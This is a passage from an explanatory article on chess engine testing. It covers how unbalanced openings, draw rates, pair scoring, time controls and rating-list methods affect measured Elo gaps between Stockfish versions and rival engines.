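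KomodoDragon didn't get stronger when the openings changed. Some of the positions were so good for White that each engine won with the white pieces. A pair of games like this adds a win and a loss to both engines' records, which pulls the ratio of wins to losses towards 1, although it contains no evidence about which engine is better.

Suppose that 60 of KomodoDragon's 81 wins came from openings in which Stockfish won the return game. Leaving out those pairs would reduce Stockfish's record to 299 wins and 21 losses, raising its win-loss ratio from 4.4 to 14.

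Pohl therefore distributes a tool that scores each pair of games as a unit. An engine that gets 2 or 1½ points from a pair wins it, and a 1–1 pair is a tie, whether it consists of two draws or one win each. This is simpler than the pentanomial method but does not distinguish a 2–0 from a 1½–½.

A higher win rate for White doesn't by itself lower the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost. With ordinary openings, Stockfish 17 won 103 pairs against Stockfish 14 for every pair it lost. With unbalanced openings, it won 156 for every pair it lost, and the Elo gap was also larger.

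But the pair ratio is not a fixed measure of strength either, because nearly the same Elo gain can go with very different ratios, depending on how many pairs are tied. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo over Stockfish 15 and won up to 12 times as many pairs as it lost. Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 Elo with a ratio of up to 4.5, and Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo with a ratio of 4. If almost every decided pair ended 1½–½, a gain of 50 Elo at a ratio of 12 would mean that 66% of pairs were tied and 3% lost. A gain of 46 Elo at a ratio of 4 would mean that 56% were tied and 9% lost.

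### One handicap and three Elo gaps

Pohl's engines were different programs, so one might have been better at certain kinds of opening. In *Stockfish 13*, Andreas Strangmüller, posting as fastgm (2021), ran a cleaner test by matching Stockfish 13 against itself, with 32 processor threads for one side and 16 for the other. He kept this difference in computing power fixed while changing the openings. Each match had 1,000 games at 60+0.6.

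| Starting positions | Wins for 32 threads | Draws | Losses | Elo gap | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary four-move openings | 67 | 923 | 10 | 20 | 6.6 |
| Drawkiller, balanced | 125 | 861 | 14 | 39 | 9.9 |
| Drawkiller, unbalanced | 333 | 517 | 150 | 64 | 8.6 |

Drawkiller is another of Pohl's artificial sets. It puts the two kings in opposite corners of the board, which encourages both sides to attack.

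All three gaps are correct for the positions the engines played, and none is the single right value for doubling the threads. A statement that a hardware upgrade is "worth 64 Elo" therefore means little unless we know which opening book was used.

Balanced positions also vary in how drawish they are, as the middle row shows. The balanced Drawkiller set lowered the draw rate by only six points but almost doubled the Elo gap. Because the standard error also grew, this reduced the number of games needed by a little more than half. Pohl wrote in the discussion that doubling the gap cuts the number to a quarter, which is true only if the standard error stays the same.

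The unbalanced set produced the largest gap, but when games were scored singly, its lead was less certain than that of the balanced Drawkiller set. If scoring in pairs halved the unbalanced set's variance, its lead would rise to about 12 standard errors, again making it the most informative of the three. For this reason, Van den Bergh argued in *Opening testing suites efficiency* that testers should compare books by normalised Elo.

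### How large should the advantage be?

If White's advantage is too large, both engines win with White and every pair of games ends 1–1. The match score is then still 50%, even though no game is drawn. Pohl points out that such pairs are as bad as draws for separating engines.

In *Unbalanced Human Openings released*, Pohl (2020) describes six tournaments he ran to find the best starting advantage. Each consisted of 1,500 games between Stockfish 8, 9, 10 and 11. The tournaments differed only in the evaluation of the starting positions.

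| Evaluation by Komodo | Draw rate | Elo spread of the four engines |
|---|---|---|
| +0.50 to +0.59 | 62.7% | 152 |
| +0.60 to +0.69 | 57.6% | 157 |
| +0.70 to +0.79 | 54.7% | 160 |
| +0.80 to +0.89 | 49.7% | 163 |
| +0.90 to +0.99 | 47.9% | 155 |
| +1.00 to +1.09 | 41.5% | 147 |

The spread was widest at a draw rate of about 50%, as the calculation from Stockfish's curves suggests. But each engine played only 750 games per tournament, so differences of a few Elo points could be due to chance, and the exact draw rate that gives the widest spread is uncertain.

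Pohl now advises testers to aim for a draw rate of 45–60% rather than a fixed evaluation, because engines use different scales. KomodoDragon 2.6 rated similar positions about 0.20 higher than version 1.0 did, and version 3.3 rated them about 0.25 lower than 2.6. Draw rates also rise with faster hardware, longer games and stronger engines. The 2024 edition therefore has eight overlapping levels, each with a draw rate about five percentage points lower than the one before. Testers start with the lowest level and move up if they get too many draws.

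The lower limit of 45% seems less important than the upper one. In 3,000-game matches between Stockfish 16 and Torch, another top engine, Pohl raised the advantage until the draw rate had fallen from 55% to 35%. The Elo gap fell only from 79 to 75. Stockfish's lead fell from 19 to 15 standard errors when games were scored individually, and scoring them in pairs would probably recover part of that loss. A balanced set with 92% draws gave a gap of only 15 Elo over 1,000 games.

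Even a well-calibrated book contains some openings that are too one-sided. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a post on the Stockfish project's discussion page, PavelChess reported a 1,000-game match in which one copy of Stockfish searched twice as many positions per move as the other. The favoured copy won 416 games, drew 462 and lost 122. PavelChess concluded that about 25% of the 500 openings were too unbalanced for even a two-to-one handicap to produce a decided pair.

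The match gives little evidence that a quarter of the book is useless. If White won all the decisive games, the favoured copy won 83% of its games with White and the other copy 24%. Even if every opening had been equally good for White, about 20% of pairs would have ended 1–1 by chance. The developers replied that they were monitoring the openings and saw no urgent need to change the book, and invited PavelChess to build and test a better one.

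### Openings in the TCEC championship

Stockfish's developers can play hundreds of thousands of short games to settle a close question, but a championship with long games doesn't have time for that many. The average game in the final of TCEC's 27th season lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). At that rate, 100 games take 18 days of continuous play.

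TCEC uses more biased openings in the leagues where it expects more draws. The two lowest leagues use openings without deliberate bias, because their engines differ more in strength and play faster games. In League 1, the opening evaluation is usually 0.40 to 0.65 in favour of one colour, and in the Premier League 0.50 to 0.80. Jeroen Noomen chose a separate book of 50 openings for the final, and some of their evaluations exceed 1.00. The organisers reason that a final with 95 draws might be decided by three wins to two, which could easily be luck.

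For the 2025 final, Noomen and two helpers had Stockfish and Leela analyse each candidate opening for 7 to 10 minutes on a computer with 512 threads. Most of those chosen had evaluations between 0.90 and 1.10, which Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes as "on the edge of a win and a draw". Two of the chosen openings favoured Black, and some came from Pohl's collection.

The share of draws has fallen a long way since the 10–9 final of 2019. These are some of the finals Stockfish has won, from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*:

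| Season | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 20 (2020–21) | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| 24 (2023) | Leela | 20 | 64 | 16 |
| 27 (2024–25) | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

The engines also changed over this period, so the openings aren't the only possible cause. But stronger engines would normally draw more. The last two finals in the table had far fewer draws than the 65–80% in TCEC's published policy, and the 2026 final was also below Pohl's lower limit. Some of its decisive games came in pairs that cancelled out. In the Robatsch defence, for example, Reckless won with White and Stockfish won the return game, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark*.

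The season 20 final shows the effect of bias within a single match, because Noomen ordered the openings from least to most unbalanced. According to Grandmaster Matthew Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Stockfish and Leela had five wins each after 70 games. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 and lost three, as the draw rate fell from 86% to 60%. Sadler attributes Stockfish's lead to better play on both sides of unbalanced positions. This is plausible, but two equal engines would split 12 decisive games at least this unevenly about 15% of the time.

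Sadler had mixed feelings about that season's Premier Division, which used a new opening book that was even more biased. Leela won 24 of its 28 games with White and Stockfish won 22, and he thought they should have had to work harder to qualify.

### Armageddon scoring

Changing the scoring can also remove draws. In an Armageddon game, a draw counts as a win for Black, and White receives an advantage in return, usually extra time in human chess. For engines, Kaufman proposed a restriction on castling. *Armageddon Openings for Computerchess* (Pohl, 2019) turned this proposal into sets of openings. White may castle only on the king's side and Black only on the queen's side, where castling takes longer to prepare.

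Pohl tested the idea with a version of Stockfish that had half as much time as its opponent, Komodo. Over 500 games, Stockfish's lead was 48 Elo with ordinary openings and scoring, and 104 Elo with the castling restriction and Armageddon scoring.

Much of this increase comes from the scoring itself. Suppose that the openings favour White so much that Black never wins. White then scores 1 or ½ in each game under ordinary scoring, and 1 or 0 under Armageddon scoring, which counts a draw as a win for Black. Doubling the gap between the two results doubles both the engine's lead and its standard error, so if the games are scored in pairs, the two methods have exactly the same power to separate the engines.

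The size of the advantage given to one side also matters. In 2022, the World Computer Chess Championship and its companion software championship both ended in ties that the first playoff games failed to break. Each went to an Armageddon game, in which a draw counts as a win for Black, with colours assigned by lot. According to *The future of computer chess tournaments*, the participants had foreseen that Black would have an almost decisive advantage, and Black won both games. When nearly every game is a draw, this rule can amount to choosing the champion by lot.

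In *Armageddon Opening set*, Kaufman tried to make Armageddon games fair by starting them from ten short openings. In each opening, White plays only good moves, Black plays something dubious but plausible, and Stockfish's evaluation is between 0.80 and 1.20. Kaufman also required White to have won about half the games with that opening in an existing collection. For example, White had won 51% of the 577 games that began 1.e4 b6.

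Twenty Armageddon games can separate only engines that are quite far apart in strength. Kaufman hoped that 20 games, one with each colour from every opening, would be enough to identify the stronger engine unless the two were very close. But if we treat the games as independent, an engine needs 15 wins to reach the usual 5% significance level. To have an 80% chance of doing so, it must be strong enough to win about 80% of its Armageddon games, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 110 Elo from the same openings under ordinary scoring.

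A fair opening may not stay fair as engines improve. Kaufman pointed out that better play should produce more draws from a position that is theoretically drawn but fewer from one that is theoretically won. Nobody knows which kind a position is when it lies near the border between the two. When Pohl gave the engines seven times as much time, White's share of wins fell from 58.8% to 54.8% with the castling restriction and rose from 60.0% to 62.0% with an extra pawn. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

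### Faster games and unequal time

When games are shorter, engines make more mistakes and testers can fit more games into a day. Strangmüller also played 512 games between the 32-thread and 16-thread copies at 5 minutes plus 3 seconds, using ordinary openings. The draw rate rose from 92.3% to 95.9%, and the Elo gap fell from 20 to 12. For the same certainty, the slower match needed about 1.6 times as many games, and each game took five times as long, so it needed about eight times as much computing time.

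The 2023 World Computer Chess Championship also adopted faster games and doubled the number played. But speed alone may not be enough. In that year's speed event, all four engines were tied after 12 rounds, and technical problems or operators' mistakes had decided most of the games that weren't drawn. The organisers added six rounds in which the engines played from preselected starting positions instead of using their own opening books. Four of the 12 games in those rounds were won through play on the board.

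Giving one colour more time is a possible substitute for an unbalanced opening. In *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*, Laskos compared the two methods in games that began from endgame positions, which are very likely to end in draws. He ran 3,000 games between Stockfish 8 and a newer version under each condition.

| Condition | Draw rate | Lead divided by standard deviation, scored in pairs |
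|---|---|---|
| Balanced positions, equal time | 95.8% | 0.047 |
| Balanced positions, White has four times as long | 94.3% | 0.060 |
| Unbalanced positions, equal time | 54.4% | 0.098 |

Giving White extra time hardly reduced the draws. Laskos estimated that unbalanced positions scored in pairs need about one-seventh as many games as the usual method of scoring balanced positions individually. If both are scored in pairs, unbalanced positions need about a quarter as many games as balanced ones. Each figure in the last column has a margin of error of 0.036, so even that ratio is very uncertain.

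### Do unbalanced openings test the same skill?

When each engine plays an unbalanced opening from both sides, the bias cancels out and only the difference between the engines remains. Evert, a participant in Laskos's discussion, objected that a tester who unbalances the opening is only confirming the bias they introduced. That would be true if each engine played only one colour.

It is harder to tell whether results from unbalanced openings predict results from balanced ones. Kappe (2022), in *The trouble with UHO*, asked whether anyone had tested this. Kaufman answered that unbalanced openings greatly exaggerate the Elo gap, but that the engine that wins with them usually wins with normal openings too. He called the correlation "high but not perfect". A better search method should help in both kinds of position, but a neural network may have learned more from one kind, so a new network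 could do better with one set of openings and worse with the other.

*Stockfish 16 vs Stockfish 15.1* (Kaufman, 2023) gives an example of the exaggeration. In 1,000-game matches, the newer version gained 45 Elo with Pohl's openings and 11.5 with a standard book. In Pohl's own experiment, Stockfish beat KomodoDragon with every opening set, by margins ranging from 17 to 110 Elo. Both cases involve engines that clearly differ in strength, so they are weaker evidence about close contests, where a small difference between the two skills could reverse the order.

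Stockfish's developers had a similar concern when they switched to unbalanced openings for testing in August 2021, which was expected to lower the draw rate from around 90% to around 50%. *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* (Pohl, 2021) quotes a note warning that the new book would slightly favour changes that help in "sharp" positions, and that nobody could predict the long-term effect. The project's maintainer later reported one case in which the two kinds of book gave quite different Elo gains, but called the overall experience good, a verdict Pohl quotes in *Balanced opening lines or advantageous opening lines?*, a discussion started by Matovic (2024).

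Another critic, in *Stockfish and Tactics*, complained that the project had stopped its regular checks with a balanced book in June 2023, and argued that an engine meant to be strong at chess should prove it from ordinary positions. The matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 answer much of this complaint. Version 14 came out shortly before the switch to unbalanced openings, so nearly all the development between the two versions relied on them. The improvement clearly carried over to ordinary openings, where Stockfish 17 was much stronger, though testing with a balanced book might have produced even more progress there.

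Other objections concern the purpose of the test. In *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (2025), Arthur Matheus called the positions irrelevant to human chess because top players begin from roughly equal ones. Pohl replied that all his lines come from human games. But he selects lines in which Black has gone wrong, so they are not typical of those games. In Matovic's discussion, Peter Berger argued that people who use engines to study chess care about equal positions. A test that begins with a bad opening leaves out much of what they want to know.

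TCEC takes the opposite view and wants its champion to handle positions that the engine would never choose. An opening book can suit one of these purposes but not the other. Someone who wants to predict the score of a match from ordinary openings should test with ordinary openings, even if it takes many more games. Kaufman noted that when top engines play such matches with many processor cores and long time controls, the predicted difference will soon be about zero Elo, whichever engine is better.

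## Why do rating lists disagree about the size of the same gap?

The Stockfish project announced gains of up to 46, 46 and 44 Elo for versions 17, 18 and 19, which add up to a lead of up to 136 over version 16. On Stefan Pohl's list, the same lead is 94. On another site, the gain from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 18 is 395, 244 or 225 points, depending on how much time the engines get. All these figures can be right, because a rating gap describes the score under particular conditions, and those conditions differ between lists.

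Rating compression means the same difference in strength shows up as a smaller gap. Longer thinking time, balanced openings and draws all cause it. Rating inflation means rating numbers or gaps grow by more than strength does. It can come from a shifted anchor, testing against closely related systems, adding up the best result of each release, or unbalanced openings, which turn small differences in play into wins.

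No list gives the true gap, so whether 94 is too small or 136 is too large depends on which conditions we care about.

### Stockfish 11 to 18 at three time controls

Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the versions of Stockfish at three time controls, using the same type of processor and the same book of balanced eight-move openings. The middle time control is 7.5 times as long as the shortest, and the longest is a little over twice as long as the middle one.

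| Upgrade | 8+0.08 | 60+0.6 | 144+1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 12 | 168 | 105 | 90 |
| 12 to 16 | 189 | 119 | 91 |
| 16 to 18 | 38 | 20 | 44 |
| 11 to 18 | 395 | 244 | 225 |

In each of the first two rows, the gap at 60+0.6 is about 63% of the gap at 8+0.08. Longer games shrank the gain from Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network, by the same proportion as the later gains, which came from many smaller changes.

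Draws are the likely cause of the disagreement, as they were in the matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14. The older versions may also gain more from extra time than the newer ones, and ratings alone can't separate the two effects.

The third row breaks the pattern, with its largest gain at the longest time control. The table doesn't list opponents or margins of error, but some of its ratings fall from one release to the next. Stockfish 15.1 is nine points below Stockfish 15 at 60+0.6, and Stockfish 15 is seven points below Stockfish 14.1 at the longest time control. Unless those releases really were weaker, errors of five to ten points must be common. With errors that large, gains of 38, 20 and 44 are too close together to show how thinking time affected the latest versions.

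### Some of the compression comes from the rating program

Computer Chess Index and CCRL both calculate their ratings with BayesElo, whose default settings treat a draw as strong evidence that two engines are close. CCRL (2026) computed its Blitz list of 16 May from 1,961,809 games between 2,782 programs, played at the equivalent of two minutes plus one second a move. The openings come from general books of up to 12 moves.

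Stockfish 17.1 leads that list with a rating of 3,792 and a margin of error of 10. It scored 62.2% against opponents rated 76 points lower on average. Under Elo's formula, a 62.2% score corresponds to a gap of 87 points, so the listed gap is about an eighth smaller.

Listed rating gaps can differ more from those given by Elo's formula when draws are more common. SCCT (2025), a hobby list with games of 15 minutes plus 3 seconds, had a draw rate of 93% in November 2025. Stockfish scored 55% and was rated 18 points above its average opponent, but Elo's formula converts that score into a gap of a little over 30 points. Pohl's list follows the formula much more closely. Stockfish 16 scored 36.9% against Stockfish 19, which the formula converts into a gap of 93 points, and the list shows 94.

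Changing the rating program's settings also changes the scale. In a discussion of the lists from CCRL (2012), one participant warned against comparing the Chess960 list with the two main ones because CCRL hadn't yet recalculated the Chess960 ratings with its new BayesElo settings.

### 136 points or 94

*VLTC Stockfish testing (vs. latest Stockfish release)* (Pohl, 2026) gives each engine 30 minutes plus 5 seconds a move on a single processor thread. All games start from unbalanced openings, played once with each colour. The list of 27 November has 13 engines, including five older Stockfish releases, and each has played 3,000 games against Stockfish 19 and none against the others. Most of the margins are 9 points. White won 14,243 of the 39,000 games, Black won 41, and the rest were draws.

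The next table compares the three upgrades.

| Upgrade | Announced gain, "up to" | Pohl's list | 8+0.08 | 60+0.6 | 144+1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 17 | 46 | 35 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 17 to 18 | 46 | 29 | 31 | 10 | 27 |
| 18 to 19 | 44 | 30 | – | – | – |
| Total | 136 | 94 | – | – | – |

The last three columns are from Computer Chess Index, whose table predates Stockfish 19.

The upgrade from Stockfish 18 to 19 offers the cleanest comparison. The Stockfish project announced a gain of up to 44 points, while Pohl matched the same two versions directly and found 30 points, plus or minus 9. Both figures come from one Stockfish playing another, so self-play can't explain the difference. Pohl's games are very long, which lowers the gap. But the announcements for versions 17, 18 and 19 give no openings, time controls or margins of error, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from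 thinking time.

The words "up to" explain some of the rest. If the project tests a release under several conditions and announces the best result, the announced gains from several releases can total more than the gain under any one condition. Suppose one release gains 46 points in fast games and 30 in slow games, and the next gains 30 in fast games and 46 in slow ones. The announced gains total 92 points, but the actual gain is 76 at either speed.

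Choosing the best result also tends to select measurements that are too high by chance. If a release truly gains 40 points under each of four conditions, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the four will be about 42 on average. Over three releases, this adds about 6 points to the total measured gain.

Adding every announced gain would make the disagreement worse. The Stockfish project announced gains of up to 20 points for version 17.1 and 46 points for version 18, both measured from version 17. The 46 points already include the 20, so counting both would wrongly raise the total from 136 to 156.

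A third list, SCCT (2026), put Stockfish 18 only 3 points ahead of Stockfish 17, compared with 29 points in Pohl's list. SCCT's tournament was mainly between Stockfish releases from 2020 to 2026 and used what it calls strong openings. Stockfish 18 drew 73% of its games.

### Close relatives and other opponents

Engine developers usually test a new version against the previous one. Stockfish's developers measured version 16's gain of up to 50 Elo over version 15 this way. Two versions of an engine share most of their code and evaluate most positions alike, so the newer one may do slightly better in nearly every kind of position. Some of those improvements may never matter against an unrelated engine.

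The evidence for this kind of inflation is mixed. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder had Stockfish 18 play 27,000 fast games against nine other engines, only one of them an older Stockfish. It came out 28 points above Stockfish 17.1. The announced gains were 46 points for version 18 and 20 for version 17.1, a difference of 26, so this test shows little sign of inflation. But the 26 is a difference between two best results and could easily be several points off.

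The choice of opponent mattered more in Schröder's matches against Leela Chess Zero. Leela scored 55.8% over 3,000 games against Stockfish 17.1, a lead of 40 Elo, but 49.3% against Stockfish 18, a deficit of 5. Stockfish therefore gained 45 Elo against Leela between the two versions, with a margin of error of about 9, compared with 28 Elo against the other nine engines.

When Schröder recalculated the list with both matches included, Leela was rated 3,811 and Stockfish 18 was rated 3,806, although Stockfish 18 had won their match by 422 wins to 382. Leela's rating still included its good result against Stockfish 17.1. The error margins are about 3 points each, so the order at the top is uncertain, but even a correctly calculated list can rank the loser of a long match first.

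CCRL had a similar case with two versions of the engine Texel. Version 1.07 was 10 points ahead of 1.06 on the complete list. CCRL also publishes a "pure list" with one version of each engine, chosen automatically from results against common opponents, and that list included 1.06 instead of 1.07.

Gaps between different engines vary even more. Stockfish 17.1 leads Obsidian 16, another top engine, by 54 points on Schröder's list and by 14 on CCRL's Blitz list. CCRL's error margins for the two engines are 10 and 13 points, which give a margin of about 16 for the gap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. White won 31.6% of Stockfish 18's games on Schröder's list and Black won 6.3%, which suggests that the openings favoured White. The CCRL entries ran on eight processors, and CCRL's testers choose their own opening books and opponents.

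### Anchors and pools

A rating list's makers can anchor it at any level they like. Pohl fixes Stockfish 19 at 3,905 and calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human rating exists for engines this strong.

The level of a rating means little, as CCRL's two lists for shuffled starting positions show. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in Chess960 and 3,829 in Chess324, which shuffles the pieces differently.

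| Engine | Chess960 | Points behind Stockfish 18 | Chess324 | Points behind Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 18 | 4,093 | – | 3,829 | – |
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 4,101 | −8 | 3,822 | 7 |
| Dragon 3.3 | 3,998 | 95 | 3,734 | 95 |
| Halogen 16 | 3,895 | 198 | 3,708 | 121 |

Stockfish's lead over Dragon is the same on both lists, even though each engine's rating differs by 264 points between them. Its lead over Halogen differs by 77 points, far more than the margins of error of 5 to 10 points can explain. Adding a constant to one list would align the ratings of Stockfish and Dragon, but not those of Stockfish and Halogen. The two games may require different skills, and the engines face different opponents on each list.

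An engine's rating can change while the engine stays the same. In a discussion of the August lists from CCRL (2025), Yves De Billoëz noted that one version's rating had changed over the months, and suspected that stronger new engines were lowering the ratings of those below them. This would happen if the list kept its average fixed. For example, if a list of 100 engines adds one rated 200 points above the average, the others would each drop by about 2 points, and the gaps between them would stay the same.

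Subtracting ratings from lists of different dates can misstate a gap. In December, CCRL (2025) rated Stockfish 17.1 at 4,081 for Chess960. The September rating of 4,093 for Stockfish 18 seems to show a gain of 12 points. But Torch v4, which hadn't changed, fell from 4,090 to 4,081 over the same period. Stockfish 17.1 was 9 points behind Torch in December and Stockfish 18 was 12 ahead in September, so the gain relative to Torch was 21. In February, before most of this drift, CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4,103, which is 22 points above version 17.1 in December. Each rating has a margin of around 10 points, so the drift could be partly chance, but using Torch as a reference does no harm and removes any change in the list's overall level.

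### When one list mixes opening books

A rating list with many contributors has trouble enforcing a single opening book. Banks reports in *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15* that CCRL had 25 testers on one of its lists by the time it tested Stockfish 15. CCRL allows any generic book of up to 12 moves, as long as all engines in a match or tournament use the same one. Kirill Kryukov, who runs the group's software, explained that using one book is easy for a lone tester, but everyone in a large team has preferences.

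Mixing opening books in one rating list does little harm if the books are all about equally drawish. In *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (Schüle and Kaufman, 2021), Larry Kaufman warned that if some testers in a group use unbalanced openings and others use normal ones, the rating differences will depend mostly on how many games each engine played with each kind of book. Werner Schüle asked whether this would still happen if the engines played each opening with both colours, and Kaufman said it would. Swapping colours removes the advantage of the better side, but it doesn't make the two kinds of book produce the same gap.

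Pohl's match between Stockfish 15 and KomodoDragon shows how large the effect could be. The next table mixes his results from the most drawish book with those from one of the unbalanced sets.

| Share of games with unbalanced openings | Stockfish's score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.4% | 17 |
| 10% | 53.6% | 25 |
| 50% | 58.2% | 57 |
| 90% | 62.8% | 91 |
| 100% | 63.9% | 99 |

Suppose two identical copies of Stockfish enter a list and play only KomodoDragon. One tester uses unbalanced openings for 10% of the first copy's games, and another uses them for 90% of the second copy's games. The list will show a 66-point gap between the two copies. More games would shrink the margins of error and make the false gap look more certain.

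Kaufman noted that the problem would disappear if every engine played half its games with each kind of book, but he thought this unrealistic when testers choose their own books. An alternative is to publish separate ratings for the two kinds of opening.

### The same settings on another computer

The same engine settings can give different results. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (October 2026) describes an experiment in which students limited Stockfish 15.1 to three levels of strength and gave it 10 milliseconds a move. They ran the games on a shared server, then repeated the experiment on a laptop with a newly written program to manage the games.

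| Strength setting | Draws on the server | Draws on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (1320) | 1.1% | 18.8% |
| Middle (2000) | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Highest (2500) | 16.2% | 24.2% |

Draws became more common with strength on the server, but on the laptop the middle setting drew least. The laptop probably searched more positions in 10 milliseconds, but the program that ran the games was also different, so the hardware may not explain the change. A further run used the laptop's program on a single-core cloud processor, and its draw rates were within 4.2 percentage points of the laptop's, which suggests that the program mattered more than the machine.

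The three settings also failed to fit on one Elo scale. The middle setting won all 200 of its games against the lowest. The highest setting scored 93.8% against the middle one, a gap of 470 points, and 93.9% against the lowest, a gap of 474. Its lead over the lowest should have been far larger, because it should equal its lead over the middle setting plus the middle setting's lead over the lowest. A list that gives each setting a single rating must compromise between these results, and the compromise depends on how many games each pair plays. CCRL limits this distortion by normally playing only 30 games between any two engines.

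The engines were deliberately weakened and made fast, partly random moves. Engines at full strength may be much more consistent, but the results are still a good reason to doubt comparisons between lists that share only a version number and a nominal time control.

### Two checks from human chess

FIDE's change of March 2024 is an example of gaps shrinking overnight without any change in how people play. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the formula for players rated between 1,000 and 2,000:

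new rating = 0.6 × old rating + 0.4 × 2,000

Lower-rated players had been scoring better than their ratings predicted because their ratings had sunk too low, and this deflation at the bottom of the list had widened the gaps. FIDE raised the lower ratings so that results would again match the expected scores in its handbook. A player at 1,500 moved up to 1,700 while a player at 2,000 stayed there, so the gap between them fell from 500 points to 300.

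Milvang needed older games for his model, so he estimated the correction for each month. His formula converts a 100-point gap between players rated below 2,000 to 67 properly scaled points in January 2016 and only 57 in April 2023. FIDE's compression therefore corrected inflated gaps, and is unrelated to the compression that draws cause in engine lists.

The second check concerns improvement that ratings can't show. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) covers 3.9 million tournament games from March 2015 to November 2023. With ratings held fixed, draws were 4.3 percentage points more common after the Covid interruption than before. The median rating fell only slightly, from 1,951 to 1,928, which should have made draws slightly less common.

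Among pairs of players who had met with the same colours in both periods, draws still rose by about 4 points at given ratings, so changes in who was playing don't account for the increase. It wasn't an existing trend either, since the draw rate had been almost flat for the five years before.

Ratings didn't change because they depend only on the score. Suppose a player wins 50 of 100 games against a somewhat weaker opponent, draws 28 and loses 22, for a score of 64%. If both improve and the results become 48 wins, 32 draws and 20 losses, the score is still 64%.

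Ben-Moshe and Genesove then looked for the earlier ratings that would have produced the later results. A player rated 2,000 after the interruption got results like those of a 2,144 player before it, and one rated 1,700 got results like those of a 1,906 player. This conversion accounts for more than 90% of the change in wins, draws and losses, and makes 100 later points equal to about 79 earlier ones. By the earlier scale, the later ratings were therefore too low and the gaps between them too large.

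They connect the improvement with Stockfish 12, which came out in September 2020 and gave everyone a free engine with a neural network. The timing fits, but they had no data on who used the engine or on the moves played. Players at the same rating could also have drawn more often because they were more willing to agree to draws. Whichever explanation is right, an engine list could stay exactly the same if all the engines in its pool improved equally, and a rising draw rate might be the only sign of the improvement.

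### What must stay fixed when we compare two gaps

Before treating a difference between two gaps as a difference in strength, we should check that these conditions match:

- The engines: the same versions, with the same number of processors. CCRL's Blitz list ranks engines on one processor alongside engines on eight, and counts the ability to use more of them as part of an engine's strength.
- The openings: the same book, or the same mixture of books for every engine, with each position played from both sides.
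- The amount of search: the same time control on equally fast machines. CCRL adjusts its testers' clocks by measuring how fast Stockfish 10 runs on each computer. For its later experiments, the October 2026 study fixed the search at 3,000 positions a move, which removes the effect of processor speed.
- The opponents: the same ones, in the same proportions. Otherwise, a good result against one unusual engine can shift a rating by several points.
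- The calculation: one run of one rating program, with the same settings, for all the games.

For some pairs, no choice of conditions is neutral. Leela runs on a graphics card and Stockfish on ordinary processors, and participants in Schröder's discussion argued about whether his match was fair. Jonathan Rosenthal doubted that a fair configuration exists and asked testers to state their hardware whenever they post results. Uri Blass did not object even to giving one side a hundred times as long to think, as long as the tester says so.

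The margins of error need checking too, because lists calculate them differently. SCCT gives Stockfish 18 a margin of 5 points after 1,176 games. CCRL gives Stockfish 17.1 a margin of 10 after 3,086 games, and Pohl gives Stockfish 18 a margin of 9 after 3,000. The usual formula for the standard error of a score would give 95% margins of about 10 for SCCT, 6 for CCRL and 7 for Pohl. SCCT's figure is close to a single standard error, so its 3-point gap between Stockfish 18 and 17 is much less precise than it looks.

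The margin for a gap is also larger than the margin for either rating. If the two ratings have independent margins a and b, the margin for the gap is √(a² + b²). On Pohl's list, Stockfish 18 is 18 points above Stockfish 17.1. Neither is the fixed reference, so both margins count, and the margin for the gap is 13. Schröder's figure of 28 points for the same upgrade, which comes from much faster games against other opponents, is within that margin.

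## Can strength be measured other than by even matches?

Testers can give the weaker engine more thinking time until the match is level, compare how two engines do against a third, or judge the moves instead of the results. The first method gives an easily understood number, but that number depends on the speed of the games. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it in fast games, and about 16 times as long in slower ones. The other two methods depend just as much on the tester's choice of opponent or judge.

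### Giving the weaker engine more time

The tester fixes the stronger engine's time control and gives the weaker engine more time in each successive match until both score 50%. The result is the ratio of the two times, which Stockfish's developers call the equivalent time odds.

At each time ratio, the tester only has to find out which engine is ahead. Elo's formula, Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's model give different sizes for a gap, but all three give zero when wins equal losses, so they would all give the same figure for how much extra time makes a match even.

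The Stockfish project's equal-time matches between versions 17 and 14 were the first step in such an experiment. The next table adds the matches in which Stockfish 14 had more time and shows Stockfish 17's Elo lead.

| Stockfish 17's time | Openings | Equal time | 4 times | 6 times | 8 times | Level at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10+0.1 | Ordinary | 108 | 11 | −5 | −15 | 5.3 times |
| 10+0.1 | Unbalanced | 165 | 42 | 7 | −18 | 6.5 times |
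| 60+0.6 | Ordinary | 72 | 19 | 12 | 7 | more than 8 |
| 60+0.6 | Unbalanced | 164 | 88 | 63 | 46 | more than 8 |

The figures of 5.3 and 6.5 come from interpolating between the two nearest matches. They fit the Stockfish 17 announcement, in which the developers told users of version 14 that they could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality.

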